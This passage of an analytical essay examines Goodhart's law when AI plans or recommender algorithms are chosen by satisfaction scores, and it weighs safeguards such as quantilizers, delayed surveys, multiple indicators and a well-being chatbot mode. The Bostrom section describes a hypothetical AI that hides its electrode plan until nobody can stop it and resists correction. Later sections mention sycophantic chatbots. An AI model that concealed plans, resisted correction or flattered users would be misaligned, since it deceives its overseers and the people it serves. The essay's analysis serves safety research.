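The harm from selection depends on how often *D* takes extreme values. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove that if *D* is normally distributed, stricter selection keeps raising *V*, though the score gradually becomes less informative among the top plans. They also consider power laws, under which extreme values are far more common. If *D* follows a power law and *V* has an upper limit, stricter selection first raises *V* and then lowers it, until the winner is on average no better than a plan chosen at random. By their rough rule for power laws, a correlation of 0.9 between score and goal justifies discarding only about half of the plans.

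The 0 to 10 scale limits the problem somewhat, because a city that starts at 6.6 can gain at most 3.4 points. But *D* could still be much larger than any gain from the housing plan.

A planner could respond by selecting less strictly. *Embedded Agency* describes a quantilizer, which chooses at random from, say, the top 1% of options. This can help when the most extreme options are the dangerous ones. But in the second row of the table with invented numbers, it would reduce the real benefit from 0.31 to about 0.25 points, because *D* would also account for most of the lead of nearly every option in the top 1%.

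### A user whose preferences drift

El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulate an algorithm that recommends content to one user for 100 rounds. Each item is a number, and the user is most satisfied when it is close to their current preference. The user begins with a preference of 0.2, but it shifts towards the content they have already seen. After each item, they say whether they would like the next number to be higher or lower, and the algorithm adjusts. The candidate algorithms differ in how much they adjust.

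The evaluator knows the user's starting preference but underestimates how addictive the content is. It assumes that after 100 rounds the original preference will still make up a third of the user's current one, when it will make up about 5%. Across 100,000 candidate algorithms, predicted and actual satisfaction had a correlation of 0.8, which would reassure most evaluators. The algorithm with the highest predicted satisfaction had a prediction of 61,099 but reached only 986. The best candidate would have reached 56,539.

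El-Mhamdi and Hoang acknowledge that this isn't compelling evidence about real systems. Part of the collapse probably comes from their very steep satisfaction formula. An item 0.1 away from what the user wants gives only about a ninetieth of the satisfaction of one 0.01 away.

The simulation also differs from the city's problem because its evaluator fails by making a wrong forecast. The simulation's goal is the user's satisfaction by the standards they have at the time, including any that the algorithm gave them. If the evaluator had estimated the addiction correctly, it would have chosen the best algorithm, and the result would have counted as a success even though hardly anything remained of the user's original preference. The city's forecast of 7.6 for the mood plan is correct, but the city mistakenly treats that forecast as all that matters.

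### Bostrom's literal-minded AI

Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) describes a more dramatic failure, which he calls perverse instantiation, where an AI achieves the goal its programmers wrote down in a way they never intended. John Danaher's summary for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies explains how hard it is to prevent this with extra rules. An AI told to make people smile might paralyse their faces in a grin. If the programmers forbid it to interfere with facial muscles, it might stimulate the part of the brain that controls them. An AI told to make people happy might put electrodes in their pleasure centres.

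According to *Superintelligence 12*, notes for a reading group on Bostrom's book, he argues that such an intelligent machine would know what people meant, but its goal would still be to make them smile. *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an extract from the book, describes an imaginary AI whose goal is to make its project's sponsor happy. At first it does this by being helpful and making money. Once it is clever enough to see that electrodes would work better, it may hide the idea until nobody can stop it.

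This scenario assumes an AI that acts on its own, pursues one fixed goal and becomes powerful enough to resist correction. It also assumes that electrodes would delight the sponsor, which the evidence on wanting and liking makes less certain. Critics add that it assumes programmers write the goal down in advance. *Superintelligence as superethical* (Petersen, 2016) argues that programmers can't write down a goal as complex as human happiness, and that an AI would have to learn what the goal means by making its beliefs and aims fit together, which leaves some room for ethical reasoning.

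These objections don't defeat the selection argument, because it assumes much less. The planner may have no goals of its own and may fully understand that the city wants better lives. The argument requires only that the planner produce a varied list and the evaluator choose by the score. People can read the winning plan before anyone carries it out, and the residents may vote for it. But the argument can lead to Bostrom's catastrophe only if the people who read the plan also accept it.

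### Later surveys

The simplest remedy is to score a plan by the satisfaction forecast for a year or more after it begins. This would rule out the heroin drip. It would probably also rule out a companion whose benefit disappears before the next evening, and a chatbot whose compliments users soon distrust.

Measuring satisfaction later would not help with constant bliss, or with a drug that caused no tolerance. Distant forecasts are also less accurate, and their errors behave like *D*. With 1,000 plans to choose from, the highest-scoring one will tend to be one whose long-term effects the evaluator has overestimated, so a later date can replace one source of inflated scores with another.

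A better version would survey residents several times, such as after a day, a month and a year, and keep the results separate. A single average could hide that a rise was fading.

### Several indicators

Petersen points out that an AI may find it harder to cheat on several different reward signals at once than on just one, but he doubts that this would stop an AI that can alter its own reward system. Majka and El-Mhamdi suggest combining several measures of the same goal, but leave the details to future research. *Optimising for Flourishing* (2026) also argues that AI systems and economies need measures of human flourishing instead of narrow ones such as revenue or engagement.

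Averaging helps much only if the indicators are wrong for different reasons. In the example where *D* has a standard deviation of 0.9, averaging four indicators with entirely separate errors would raise the winner's real benefit from 0.31 to 0.54 points. If the indicators shared three-quarters of the variance in *D*, the benefit would rise only to 0.34. Drugs and electrodes are likely to produce shared errors, because a very good mood can raise all the answers together.

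A stricter rule would reject any plan that lowered any of the indicators. This would detect emotional blunting when relief from worry hides a drop in happiness, and the distress that friendly chatbots cause at parting. But it would also reject a useful antidepressant because of its side effects, and perhaps the housing plan because of two years of building noise.

*Happiness* describes a related safeguard, an "artificial conscience", in which a separate model lowers the ranking of any action whose predicted effect on well-being is below a threshold. This could stop an AI from doing something cruel, but it wouldn't stop the mood plan if the separate model also measured well-being by how pleasant people found things.

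### Checking what people do

Measures of behaviour are harder to improve through mood alone. Death records would count against the heroin drip, and a survey of who people ate with might show that AI companions were replacing friends.

The result depends heavily on which behaviour is measured. Hours of use would favour the stimulator used by Portenoy's patient, and return visits would favour a sycophantic chatbot. Some changes in behaviour are also hard to interpret, such as a resident working fewer hours after taking psilocybin.

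Goodhart's law applies to behavioural measures too. If the city added shared dinners to the score, the planner could raise it by closing the places where people eat alone. Behavioural measures work better as a check on a plan that has already been chosen, especially if the planner's training never rewarded it for doing well on that check.

### Asking people beforehand

Requiring residents' approval beforehand would protect them from many plans they would later endorse only because the plan had changed them. Hardly anyone would agree in advance to a permanent heroin drip. If each resident decided separately, people who wanted an AI companion could have one without the city giving one to everyone.

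But prior approval is an unreliable guide when someone is taking psilocybin for the first time or is severely depressed. Approval also depends on how the option is described. In the experiments on Nozick's machine, many more people accepted a pill than a machine that offered the same pleasure.

A planner could also influence what people want before anyone asks how satisfied they are. Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023) argue in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* that AI systems can reshape what people intend, so satisfying those intentions isn't enough to make a system safe. In their simple simulations, an AI changed people's values drastically even when its influence was ten to a hundred times weaker than other influences. They want AI systems to treat people's long-term agency, meaning their ability to control their own future, as a separate goal.

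Agency is a useful addition because it distinguishes cases that a satisfaction score treats alike. Recovering from depression usually gives a person more options, while a drip that nobody can leave takes them away. But agency is very hard to measure, and Mitelut and colleagues acknowledge that calculating it for everyone would be intractable.

### Asking people after they stop

Someone who has stopped taking a drug or talking to an AI companion can judge it without its influence. Leentjens's patient was competent and his stimulator was off when he chose to have it turned back on. That choice is much better evidence than a request he might have made while manic.

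But if the question comes too soon, withdrawal can make almost anything look beneficial, as in the earlier examples of daily opioids and the city's companions. A patient who stops an antidepressant, on the other hand, may relapse and take a bleak view of everything, including the drug.

Some interventions, such as a psilocybin session or edits to an embryo's genes, can't be undone. For these, the city would have to rely on careful trials and on the person's approval beforehand, which an embryo can't give.

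### A ban or a discount

Banning direct interventions would solve much of the selection problem. Removing the 50 direct plans from the example would raise the winning plan's real benefit from 0.21 to 0.92 points. A ban would also have stopped the mood plan without any argument about what makes a life go well.

The rule would seriously harm people who are ill, because it would bar antidepressants, methadone and brain stimulation for OCD, each of which gives some patients a better life. An exception for illness would help, but a planner could then gain by widening the definition of illness to cover many more people. The boundary is unclear in other ways too, since parks and free music also improve people's mood and few people would want to ban either.

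A gentler approach would discount scores according to how much of a rise is usually real. *Embedded Agency* suggests that this kind of Bayesian correction can deal with the regressional form of Goodhart's law. In the example, an evaluator would multiply the scores of ordinary plans by 0.9 and those of direct interventions by 0.1. The best direct plan would then score about 0.2 points and the best ordinary plan 0.9, so the evaluator would choose the ordinary plan. Treatments that had helped patients in good trials would get a smaller discount.

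The discounts are hard to choose because satisfaction reports alone don't show how much of a rise is real. The city would need evidence about the rest of people's lives and would have to decide which changes count as improvements. It could take treatment for illness out of the competition and let doctors and patients decide on it case by case.

### A chatbot for long-term well-being

Anderson and colleagues make the narrower proposal that every company providing large language models should offer at least one widely available mode that aims at users' long-term well-being instead of their approval of the next reply. Users would opt in. They could ask the chatbot to be a concierge that does what they request, a collaborator that thinks with them, or a coach that challenges them. When it disagreed with them, it would briefly explain why, and they could overrule it.

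Success would depend partly on what happened after a conversation. Users who agreed would answer questions days or weeks later on topics such as regret and progress towards their goals. Researchers could also use the Satisfaction with Life Scale and the PERMA Profiler, a questionnaire on positive emotion, engagement, relationships, meaning and accomplishment. Separate tests would check whether the chatbot endorsed bad ideas, deepened people's reliance on it or affected other people. Companies would repeat the tests after each major update.

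It is difficult to train a model on such distant results, because developers can learn little from one answer three weeks later about which of 200 replies helped. Anderson and colleagues suggest three methods, each needing more resources than the last. Developers could reward features of single replies that psychologists link to well-being, such as helping someone see another person's point of view. They could train a model to predict from the first part of a conversation how it will turn out. Or they could compare whole conversations by how people later felt about the outcome, which requires a lot of follow-up and patience.

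The tests for endorsing bad ideas would probably have caught the GPT-4o update before its release. The follow-ups would have detected the fall in life satisfaction in the French trial. With relationship-seeking AI, well-being questionnaires would have shown no clear difference between the friendly and cold versions, but a test for reliance should have detected the growing distress at parting.

Displacement of friends would be harder to detect. The effect through in-person contact in the Character.AI study was about 0.024 standard deviations a year later. An 80% chance of detecting a difference that small would require following about 27,000 users in each of two groups, which a large company could do but a city probably couldn't. Even then, follow-ups with users would miss the effect on their friends. Anderson and colleagues call for limits on harm to other people but don't say how to measure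 this particular harm.

The measures would be much less useful against the drugs and electrodes, which the proposal doesn't cover. The Satisfaction with Life Scale and the PERMA Profiler both rely on people's own answers, so a lasting lift in mood could raise both scores. The measures work fairly well on today's chatbots, partly because those chatbots haven't kept people's reported satisfaction up for weeks. A better chatbot trained on the same scale might be rewarded for helping a user move out of a mouldy flat, or for gradually persuading them that the mould isn't worth worrying about. Measuring regret has the same weakness, since a chatbot can reduce regret by improving people's decisions or by convincing them that they had no choice.

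Anderson and colleagues would therefore use follow-ups to evaluate chatbots first, and to train them only after researchers had validated the follow-ups. They also want explicit limits on manipulation and unjustified agreement, however people answer later. They concede that follow-ups could be biased and invade people's privacy, and that even an optional mode can steer people through its labels and default settings. If the mode is optional, the people who most enjoy hearing that they are right may also be the least likely to choose a coach.
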